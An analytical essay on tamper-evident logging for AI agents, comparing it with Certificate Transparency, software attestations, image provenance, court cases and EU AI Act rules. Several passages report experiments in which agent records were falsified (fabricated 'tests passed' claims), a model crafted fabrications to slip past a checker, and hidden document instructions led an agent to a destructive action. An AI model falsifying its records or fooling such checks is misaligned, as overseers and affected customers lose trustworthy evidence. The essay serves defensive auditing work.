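| Edit an event | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
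| Reorder events | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Show a split view | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain alone detects a change to any event except the last, so the published "90%" for edits and deletions depends on which positions were tested and could be misread as a general detection rate. Testing all 10,000 positions would have given 99.99%, though the final event may matter most.

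Merkle trees appear to solve this problem partly because of the log's length. Ten thousand events fill exactly 100 epochs, so the last event already belonged to a finished tree. An insurer's live log will usually stop partway through an epoch, so its newest events will not yet belong to any tree. The result also depends on the attacker leaving the stored digests alone. Someone who controls the machine could rebuild the tree before the next anchor goes out. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting a truncated log after a break-in requires copies kept elsewhere.

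To test the split view, they recorded a second history on a separate recorder and compared its epochs with the anchors of the original, which they could not match. Detecting a split view in practice requires someone to fetch the right anchors and make that comparison.

### References that survive handling

Sound cryptography does not guarantee that a reference will still be readable after someone photographs it. Kodathala tested 25 QR codes, each holding identifiers, a digest and a message authentication code, under eight conditions: no change, four levels of image compression, shrinking to half size, a screenshot and a crop. On average, 94% still verified. Two of the 25 failed with no change, yet all 25 passed after shrinking, so the barcode-reading software probably caused some of the failures.

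An ordinary digital signature over the image file verified only when the file was unaltered, because compressing an image changes its bytes. Three kinds of hidden watermark survived light compression but failed on every screenshot and crop. None of 25 barcodes made with the wrong key passed, but the code's length already guarantees that result.

This is good evidence that a barcode on the customer's refusal letter would survive being scanned and emailed. She could not check Kodathala's version herself, because verifying it requires the gateway's secret key. A barcode containing a plain digest or a public-key signature could be verified without a secret key.

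### Searching for the right event

The Flight Recorder's named fields are also meant to help investigators search its logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs and compared searches of those fields with text searches of a plain log. They measured precision, the share of results that are relevant.

In one scenario, hidden instructions in a document led the agent to take a destructive action. A text search for "policy_eval" or "guardrail", used to find the safeguard that had checked the action, returned 79 events, only one of them relevant (a precision of 0.013). A search for "delegation", used to find who had delegated the action, returned 13 events, also with one relevant (0.077). Searches of the named fields had a precision of 1.0 in both cases.

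The design of the comparison favours the recorder. The field search was for a particular rule, "destructive_command_check", while the text search was for any event that mentioned a safeguard. Searching the plain log for the rule's name might have worked just as well, if the log contained it. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the questions themselves, that no outside investigators took part, and that some of the improvement came from the search software.

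Named fields are easier to search than free text, but an ordinary database has them too, so an insurer could get most of this benefit without hashing anything.

### Twenty-eight false records

Unlike these experiments, one by Dai and colleagues tested whether the log was true when the software wrote it. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a widely used coding program, and inserted a small piece of code that made aider falsify that record as it ran. Zhao cites the experiment as evidence that a verified log need not be complete.

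The agent, driven by Claude Sonnet 5, worked through 14 tasks twice. In one set of 14 runs, aider left the model's first reply out of its record. In the other set, aider added a statement that the agent had rerun the tests and all had passed, which the model had never output. The hash chain verified in all 28 cases. Comparing aider's records with the log kept outside aider exposed all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications, with no false alarms on 28 untouched records.

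The hash chain's score of zero was as predictable as Nakrani's perfect score, because aider computed the chain over whatever it wrote. The outside log's score of 28 out of 28 is an experimental result, but it was easy to get because Dai and colleagues knew in advance what was false. They repeated the test with aider's network access limited to its connection to the model, and got the same counts.

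#### Records the checker had not seen

Later tests by Dai and colleagues were closer to an auditor's position. Software altered one passage in each of 115 records from five coding programs, and the checker reported 109 of the alterations without seeing the originals. It also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions that the researchers had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms concerned the last tool output of a run, which the outside log does not contain. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, one false alarm remained, but they had written some of those exceptions after reading the records.

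Dai and colleagues therefore fixed the rules in advance for 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The checker reported 64 of 66 alterations, and its test for added or changed text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Later tests on two more programs, under the same rules, found 52 of 56 alterations and again raised no false alarms. Five of those 52 count only because the researchers decoded one program's files differently from their registered scoring script.

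People and models reading the records without the outside log did much worse. Three volunteers judged each of the first set of 115 altered records. By majority, they correctly flagged 37% of these, and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered records. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42%.

Dai and colleagues then gave another model the checker's rules and asked it to insert 100 fabrications that would pass. The checker rejected all 65 that contained new text. It accepted the other 35, which repeated a genuine sentence in the wrong place, because it tested only whether the sentence had occurred. Someone could similarly copy a real "report received" entry in an insurer's log to make it look as if a missing report had arrived. A stricter rule, which let each sentence count only once, stopped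 all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one program.

#### An omission that nobody planned

The most useful finding, made by accident, was that the unmodified release of SWE-agent left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The records lacked 37 of the 412 calls that the model sent. SWE-agent had refused 35 of these, 21 because the model sent them alongside other calls and 14 because they contained a setting that SWE-agent does not accept. It reported these refusals to the model but saved neither the calls nor the refusals. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two omissions.

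SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it refused, so the record still listed what the agent did in those cases, but not what it had tried to do. Those attempts can matter as much to an investigator as the actions. If a claims agent tried three times to pay the wrong person before it denied the claim, a record of this kind would show only the denial.

This also limits what anyone can learn by replaying old traces. The real traces in the Flight Recorder test came from SWE-agent, and hashing could not restore a call that SWE-agent had already left out of them.

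As Dai and colleagues stored it, the outside log took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checks, although 1.08 times would have been enough. They tested real agents on fourteen coding tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. Eight tasks used synthetic data to recreate failures from production incidents, and the other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs. None of the agents was doing a company's daily work.

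None of these studies reports a replication by another group, although most of their authors have released their code. *Mandato* (2026), which proposes checking agents' actions against signed permissions, includes a plan for measurements "chosen so that failure is possible and informative". Testers would restart the logging software and interrupt the service that approves actions, then count how many of the calls that reached their destination have a matching log entry. They would also time an independent check of a million records against outside anchors.

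Zhao's three verdicts are also untested. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some records, re-signing the shortened log, and giving it to auditors. The test would measure how often the auditors correctly say that the evidence cannot settle a claim, and how often they report a violation that the remaining records do not establish.

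## What deployed reference systems have shown

Three systems built for other purposes give some evidence of whether anyone checks tamper-evident records in everyday use, which laboratory tests cannot settle. Certificate Transparency keeps public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Package attestations link downloadable software to the pipeline that built it, and Content Credentials attach a signed history to a photograph or video. In all three, software does most of the checking that reliably happens.

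### Why browsers made logging compulsory

A browser accepts a website's certificate if a certificate authority that it trusts has signed it. Any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless or hacked authority endangers every website. In 2011 hackers used the keys of the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue hundreds of certificates, including one for Google's domains that attackers used against internet users in Iran. Its signature was valid, and Google had no list of what DigiNotar's keys had signed. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) credits the incident with motivating Certificate Transparency.

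Certificate Transparency provides that list. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a draft, called a precertificate, to several public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to adding the entry, and the authority copies the timestamps into the finished certificate. Browsers that enforce the system block a site whose certificate lacks timestamps from enough recognised logs. The site's owner can search the logs for certificates they did not request.

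Chrome's requirements did much to get certificate authorities to participate, according to *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (2019) by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. Google announced in September 2013 that Chrome would display a company's verified name beside its web address only if the company's certificate complied. Most authorities waited until the month before the January 2015 deadline to include the timestamps. In 2016 Chrome required logging for new certificates from Symantec, which had issued some improperly. In July 2018 it began enforcing the rule for every certificate issued after April of that year. By early September the rule covered 42.6% of Chrome's encrypted connections, and 99.5% of those complied.

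Browser requirements were only part of the reason sites complied. Of the 10,000 most popular sites, 42.4% of those that complied in January 2018 had certificates that the hosting company Cloudflare obtained and logged, mostly without any browser requiring it. Most website owners had to do nothing, because a fairly small number of certificate authorities and hosting companies did the work for them.

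The logs are now enormous, but published figures for their size disagree. ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that the authority frequently issues ten million certificates a day, which comes to about 900 million a quarter. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) counts 10.94 billion certificates logged in the first quarter of 2026 and attributes 54.4% of them, or about 6 billion, to Let's Encrypt. The larger figure probably counts log entries rather than distinct certificates, since an authority sends each precertificate to more than one log and often logs the finished certificate too.

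Enforcement by software also catches honest mistakes. *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (Ayer, December 2025) identified 16 authorities whose new certificates failed in some or all mainstream browsers. Most had relied on new logs that Chrome or Apple did not yet fully recognise. Cybertrust Japan had left out a field when it copied the timestamps, which made the timestamps' signatures invalid. The browsers rejected these certificates automatically, but a week after Ayer's first public warning only five of the authorities had fixed their systems.

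Until this year, an authority could leave a certificate out of the logs if the customer did not need it to work in browsers. DigiCert (2026) let customers opt out to keep a domain name private. Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required the authorities that Chrome trusts to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate. DigiCert told its customers that the policy also requires authorities to log finished certificates, but Google's text only recommends this.

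Browsers reject unlogged certificates, so these are of little use to a website. An insurer's refusal, however, takes effect even if it is unlogged. The customer can reject a letter that lacks a log receipt, but the insurer still keeps her £3,200. Rejecting unlogged records suits actions that need somebody else's cooperation. For example, a bank could decline an agent's payment order if it lacks a log receipt.

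### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Fina said it had entered the wrong addresses while testing its systems. It submitted the certificates to public logs, but the earliest outside report in Cloudflare's timeline dates from 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate.

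Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the problem, since it operates logs and runs a monitoring service for its customers. It gives three reasons for missing it. Its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, it had not built good enough filters to pick out a suspicious certificate from the huge number issued for its own names, and the alerts were so noisy that it had not switched them on for all its domains. Staff then misjudged two reports submitted through its vulnerability programme, and the right team learned of the problem from a public mailing list.

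Cloudflare calls the detection lucky. Most programs that look up website names do not require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have issued unlogged certificates that some of them would have accepted. Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did. The logs also could not be used to establish whether anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack.

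Customers also received too many alerts. Yang and Nakarikanti write in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that Cloudflare's monitoring is on for more than 650,000 customer domains. It used to send an email about every new certificate, including routine renewals that Cloudflare had arranged, and a single certificate can renew six times a year. One customer admitted to having stopped reading the alerts and turned them off on every site.

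Cloudflare used a short reference to prevent alerts about certificates it had ordered itself. When it creates the key for a new certificate, it stores a SHA-256 digest of the public key. The alerting software computes the same digest from each log entry and sends no email if it finds a match. Cloudflare already had a fingerprint of the certificate's contents, but the ordering system could compute it only when the finished certificate arrived, after the precertificate had set off an alert. The public key exists from the start and does not change. Etcheverry and Ives likewise compute their action reference only from fields that exist before the decision.

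This filter works because Cloudflare knows which certificates it ordered. The insurance customer has no comparable list, and outsiders cannot search claims files for anything odd the way they can search public certificates.

#### Searches that miss certificates

Many site owners rely on monitors, services that download the logs and make them searchable. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested five monitors against the contents of 88 logs, using about three million certificates. None returned every relevant certificate for all the domains tested. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates were missing from the results in these earlier experiments.

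Sun and colleagues proposed "watchers", programs that send the same query to several monitors and compare the answers. In a 52-day trial in early 2020 and some follow-up experiments, their prototype found 14 potential faults in six monitors. One monitor's search was case-sensitive, so a search for "www.facebook.com" would have missed a fraudulent certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm". The researchers told the companies about the faults, and the trial is more than six years old, so the figures may not describe today's services. Comparing monitors also cannot reveal a certificate that all of them miss.

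*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) considers a site owner whose hired monitor did not report a fraudulent certificate. It describes a variant of Certificate Transparency in which tests can establish whether the monitor was at fault, for instance by having several monitors check one another. A consumer group that searched an insurer's log for entries about its members would need a similar safeguard, because a faulty index can hide an entry even when every Merkle proof is valid.

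### How the logs themselves fail

The logs have also failed to meet their own guarantees. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025 and classes 16 of them as fatal to the log.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log promised to add a certificate and never did | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates too late | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for several days | 5 | 3 |
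| The log signed inconsistent roots | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| The log contained an inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Someone compromised the private key | 1 | 1 |

A log that showed a split view would also produce inconsistent roots, but Ayer attributes all four cases to mistakes. One operator reused a log's key for a test log. Another connected a test system to live data, which ruined two logs. The fourth case followed a bungled recovery from a database fault. Two contradictory signatures from an insurer's log would therefore prove a serious failure, but not an intention to deceive.

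Certificates can go missing because many logs return a timestamp before they add the certificate. A crash or an overloaded database can then make a log lose an entry it has already promised to include. This appears to have happened to DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log in March 2025. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025) reported that the log's database was overloaded and entries appeared to be missing, and recommended retiring the log.

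Ayer recommends that a log store its new signed root before it returns any timestamp. Newer logs work this way. Let's Encrypt (2025) accepts slightly slower responses to remove the delay between promising an entry and adding it. The SCITT architecture has the same rule for log receipts. Ayer also advises operators to store entries in plain files instead of databases, and estimates that his recommendations would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. The older designs are still common. In April 2026, Stradling reported in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair* that a damaged index in one of Sectigo's logs was showing signs of corruption again after the log's operators had rebuilt it.

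Websites usually keep working when a log is lost because each certificate carries timestamps from several logs. In 2018 Chrome required at least one timestamp from a log run by Google and one from a log run by someone else. But Feisty Duck, which publishes a newsletter on web security, points out that an authority cannot issue a certificate if too few logs respond. An insurer that required its agent to register each action before taking it would have the same problem, and if it used only one log, the agent could not act while that log was down.

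### Valid provenance for malicious software

Most software is built from packages that other people wrote, which programmers download from registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can upload a malicious version. Registries have responded with attestations, signed statements that link a package file to the source code and the automated pipeline that produced it. Many attestations use the SLSA provenance format.

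Sigstore, a widely used signing service, lets maintainers sign packages without managing a signing key. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the publisher proves its identity through a service such as GitHub and receives a short-lived certificate. The publisher then signs the package, and a public log called Rekor records the signature. The log entry identifies the signer but not the registry from which a user later downloads the package.

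PyPI produces attestations by default for projects that combine the standard GitHub upload tool with "trusted publishing", which lets a pipeline upload a package without a stored password. Trail of Bits, which helped build the feature, wrote in *Attestations* (2024) that maintainers already using trusted publishing would probably not have to change anything. When the feature launched in 2024, 20 of the 360 most popular packages had attestations, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of that year's file uploads (PyPI, 2025). These figures are an imperfect measure of attestation use, because a project can use trusted publishing without producing attestations.

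These figures count only publishers, so they don't measure how many users verify provenance. npm introduced its check as a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, which an ordinary installation did not run. PyPI verified attestations when a maintainer uploaded them, but at launch the standard Python installer did not verify them again on the user's computer.

Since 2019, the Go programming language's standard tool has by default checked newly downloaded public packages against a log of digests called the checksum database, and it stops if a digest doesn't match. This prevents someone from replacing a version unnoticed, but it also preserves whatever the author first published. In February 2025, the security company Socket described a malicious imitation of the BoltDB package that dated from 2021. The attacker had later put harmless code on GitHub under the same version number. A programmer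 who read the code there would have found nothing wrong, but Go's download service continued to supply the malicious original, which matched its recorded digest.

Two attacks on npm in 2026 produced malicious packages with valid attestations. On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages through the project's own release pipeline. One package had more than 12.7 million downloads a week. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) calls the attack the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance.

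A second attack followed on 1 June. According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and added malicious code to several projects without code review. They then triggered the projects' own pipelines, which built and published at least 32 compromised packages. The attestations were accurate because Red Hat's pipeline had built the files.

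A claims agent that fell for text hidden in a plumber's report would likewise leave a genuine, correctly signed record of a wrong decision.

Attestations can still help investigators. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, credits them with helping responders audit an earlier attack on the Python package Ultralytics. They can also expose a release that bypassed the usual pipeline. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* discusses a project whose attackers uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI. If the project had used attestations, users whose lock files (lists of the exact packages a program needs) recorded them would have noticed something odd.

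Software can detect a missing or unusual attestation only by checking a package against a set of expectations. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) lists three sources of expectations under SLSA. A user can treat the first version seen as the standard for later ones, the producer can declare the expectations, or the source code can contain them. The TanStack and Red Hat packages would have passed a check that tested only whether the usual pipeline had built them. A rule that also required evidence of code review might have stopped the Red Hat packages.

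### Pictures that lose their records

Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program adds a signed record, the manifest, to the file. The manifest describes how the picture was made and includes a digest of its contents. Social media platforms often compress pictures and discard such data, so the copy most people see may have no manifest.

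The standard provides a way to recover the manifest. Before publication, software hides an identifier in the image as a watermark, or computes a fingerprint that changes little when someone compresses or resizes the image. It stores the manifest in an online repository under that identifier or fingerprint. A checking program can later extract the identifier from a stripped copy, or recompute the fingerprint, and look up the manifest.

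The recovered link is weaker than the original because the digest in the manifest no longer matches the compressed copy. Similar pictures can have matching fingerprints, and a forger may be able to copy a watermark from one picture to another, so someone has to compare the copy with what the manifest describes. Screenshots and crops can also destroy a watermark, as they did in Kodathala's test.

An intact manifest is of little use to viewers if platforms don't display its information. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. The test covered most of the largest platforms, but a single video cannot establish how often they display such information, and their practices may have changed since.

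The signing device can also have flaws. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack showed that Nikon's Z6III camera could combine an unsigned image from elsewhere with a new exposure in its multiple-exposure mode, then sign the result as authentic. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked the certificates it had issued, including those of honest photographers. The cryptography had worked, but the software had not restricted signing to pictures from the camera's own sensor. An insurer that accepts signed photographs of water damage would be exposed to the same kind of flaw.

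### What people do with provenance and warnings

Feng and colleagues, in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), showed social media posts with and without provenance information to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The information often made participants doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the provenance was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest pictures. They tended to confuse the reliability of the record with the truth of the picture. The experiment measured how people interpreted provenance information they were shown, not how many would have looked for it on their own.

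Stark and colleagues found that during one week of 2018, Chrome users in everyday browsing bypassed 47.8% of warnings that a site's certificate did not meet the logging rules. They bypassed 28.0% of all certificate warnings that Chrome allowed them to bypass, but only 4.9% of warnings about phishing or malicious software. The warnings appeared on different sites, so their wording or type may not explain the difference. Many of the worst-affected sites belonged to banks or governments, which people may have had pressing reasons to visit.

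The researchers also read 75 threads in Chrome's help forum. In 60% of them, someone tried or suggested an irrelevant fix or misunderstood the cause. Users disabled antivirus programs or reset their browsers. In 19% of the threads, users noted that the site worked in another browser. People who post in a help forum are not typical users, and many of these posts resulted from a bug that made Chrome reject correctly logged certificates.

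Ignoring the warning was often reasonable, because the cause was usually a mistake by the authority rather than an attack. False alarms could easily undermine references on refusal letters too. If most mismatches came from formatting slips, customers and claims staff would soon learn to ignore them.

### Signed records of agents' actions

There is much less experience with records of AI agents. In July 2026 Kamimura wrote that the approach behind Certificate Transparency "has not been widely applied" to the audit trails of automated systems.

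Halo-record, an open-source program by Brian Kuan, has at least some outside users. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Python package of about 5,300 lines that records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. The package stores digests and redacted summaries instead of raw values. Its redaction software looks for common patterns of secret and personal data, so it could miss unusual ones. A customer can check the chain without an account or a key but, as with any hash chain, needs an outside witness to rule out that the chain was rebuilt.

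Kuan told Zorz that the adopters were mostly engineers and security researchers "kicking the tires". He also said that companies selling agents volunteer to use such logs because "it closes deals", and that insurers and a standard called AIUC-1 were starting to create demand. He hopes to fund the project by running a paid witness service, so he has a financial interest in that demand. The article gives no figures for sales, users or errors found. People are evidently trying the program, but that doesn't show that it helps anyone settle a dispute or detect a false record.

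Kuan's best argument for such tools is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the Hugging Face report he cites, the agents took about 17,600 actions over five days, and investigators recovered only some of the logs and found it impractical to reconstruct the actions by hand. Structured records would have made the surviving logs easier to search. If a witness had held a digest and record count, investigators could have worked out how much was missing, but they would have needed a copy of the lost logs, kept elsewhere, to learn what the agents did.

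## Disputes over machine records, and what the law requires

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a digest helped the plaintiffs prove that Tesla had received a record it said did not exist. On 25 April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% liable. According to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Tesla's share came to $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

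The most detailed account of the records is Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which quotes the trial transcripts and is strongly critical of Tesla. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot" of video and sensor data. The car deleted its own copy after the servers acknowledged receipt, which left Tesla with the only accessible copy.

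When a police investigator asked for the crash data, a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and told him what to write in his request. Tesla sent call logs and a copy of the owner's manual, but not the snapshot. In June 2019 the investigator took the car's two main computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician said the data was corrupted. Tesla later told the plaintiffs that the snapshot did not exist.

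The police still had the computers. Deleting a file usually removes only the pointer to it, so the contents survive until something overwrites them. In late 2024 the court let outside engineers copy the Autopilot computer's memory chip bit for bit. According to the Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *hacker accesses crash data against tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), a hacker known as greentheonly opened a forensic copy and within minutes found the data, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

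The plaintiffs' engineer, Alan Moore, also recovered the snapshot's file name, its path on Tesla's server and its SHA-1 checksum, a digest made with an older hash function. Electrek reports that the plaintiffs used these details to subpoena the server logs. Facing a hearing on sanctions in May 2025, Tesla produced the untouched file and logs showing that it had been on the server since the evening of the crash.

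*The Washington Post* apparently reported a different ending. *Tesla denied having fatal crash data until a hacker found it* quotes it as reporting that someone at Tesla probably took "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Tesla had a second copy. Tesla says, in Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, that it made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there.

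The file name, path and checksum served as a provenance reference. They identified one file, gave its location and allowed the plaintiffs to check whatever Tesla produced. Researchers have known how to make SHA-1 collisions since 2017, but replacing a file that the car had already hashed would require a second preimage, meaning a different file with the same hash, and finding one is still infeasible. The plaintiffs had this reference only because the police had removed the computers and nobody had overwritten the chip.

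If the police had got the digest and Tesla's acknowledgement from the car in 2019, the dispute over whether the snapshot existed could have ended years earlier. They would still have needed a court to make Tesla hand over the snapshot, and a digest could not have restored a deleted file.

It is less clear that an earlier reference would have changed the verdict. At a webinar that Insurance Journal covered, Philip Koopman, an engineer, and Mike Nelson, a lawyer, emphasised Tesla's failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, its weak monitoring of drivers and its marketing. Neither suggested that the missing data had inflamed the jury, but they had not yet read the transcripts. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions the alleged deletion in discussing the punitive damages, and Electrek is certain that it influenced the jurors.

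Koopman advised owners to secure the memory card behind the dashboard after a serious crash, because it holds more complete data than the car transmits. The card also holds the only copy outside the manufacturer's control, and it can be lost with the car. Nelson said that insurers often write off such cars, and that in some of his cases an insurer had already sold the wreck for parts.

The case is still on appeal. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reported that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages. According to that report, their arguments concern the size of the award and its effect on innovation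 rather than the crash data.

### Branch accounts that Fujitsu could change

The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, for theft, fraud or false accounting. Its evidence was usually a shortfall recorded by Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran. Fujitsu held the detailed audit data. Sub-postmasters could not order extracts from it. The Post Office could, but in many cases it never obtained them for the prosecution.

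In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, decided in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

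A tamper-evident reference would have helped with the remote changes. If Horizon had printed a digest of the branch's transactions every evening, a sub-postmaster could have shown later that somebody had altered them.

A tamper-evident digest would not have helped with the bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash delivery four times, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. A digest computed that evening would have covered all four entries and matched them at every later check. Prosecutors could have used the match to persuade a jury that the figures were sound. English courts presumed at the time that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the sub-postmasters had little means of finding such evidence. They needed Fujitsu's list of known errors, which is part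 of the system's governance history rather than the record of any one transaction.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Three articles deal with logs.

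| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period, at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period, at least six months |

Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires banks, insurers and other financial institutions to keep these logs with the documentation they must already keep under financial services law.

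Under Article 12, logs must capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

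Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system. A provider could log all of a system's decisions in detail and still leave an auditor unable to tell whether anyone had approved them.

#### Two errors in the VAP draft

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the logging requirements, which were originally due to become enforceable on 2 August 2026. Systems with a use listed in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI in Annex I products has until 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Kamimura gives the original date in the VAP draft. That date may have been correct when he wrote it, since the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, the same month as his draft.

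Kamimura also lists tamper-evident storage among the requirements of Article 12, but neither that article nor Articles 19 and 26 require it. The 2026 amendments did not add this requirement, since the sequence of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) skips all three articles. Under these articles, a company could keep its logs in a text file that its own staff can edit. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist tampering by unauthorised third parties, but an operator that edits its own log is not a third party.

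The draft also overstates the duty to log human intervention and overrides "with attribution". Article 12 expressly requires names only for the people who verify biometric matches.

The IETF working-group draft that Zhao examined requires tamper-evident audit records. But Zhao notes that a "MUST" in an Internet-Draft applies only to software that claims to follow the draft and creates no legal duty.

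#### Systems and logs outside the rules

Annex III includes insurance only where AI assesses risks or sets prices for life and health cover. The logging rules therefore do not apply to an agent that decides household claims, and would not help the customer with the water damage. They would apply if the insurer used a similar agent to price health insurance.

Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A health insurer could install a pricing system in November 2027 and run it for years without the logs that Article 12 describes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

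Six months is also a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. The engineers in the Tesla case copied the chip more than five years after the crash. If the insurer also did business in Ireland, a policyholder there would generally have six years to sue over the contract. Unless financial services law required the insurer to keep the logs for longer, it could lawfully delete them in the seventh month and leave her with a digest and nothing to compare it with.

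Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control. If another company hosts the language model, the duties may not cover the host's records of the model calls. The insurer would have to secure those records by contract.

### Recorders in automated cars

Rules for cars are much more specific about what a machine must record. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver is allowed to do something else. The car must have a data storage system for automated driving, which records the time whenever the lane-keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. An investigator can use these entries to work out whether the person or the software was driving.

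The data must survive a serious crash and remain readable if the car loses power. The regulation also requires adequate protection against manipulation, such as anti-tampering design. It does not require the car to give anyone outside the manufacturer a digest, so an investigator has to trust the recorder's own protection. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles extend the recording duty to cars and shuttles that may have no driver.

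An ordinary event data recorder, by contrast, stores speed, braking and similar measurements from the last seconds before an impact. US rules require the memory to lock when an airbag deploys, so that later driving cannot overwrite it. A rule issued in December 2024 lengthens the recorded period before the crash from 5 to 20 seconds for future vehicles. These measurements can show how fast a car was going, but not necessarily why the software failed to stop the car.

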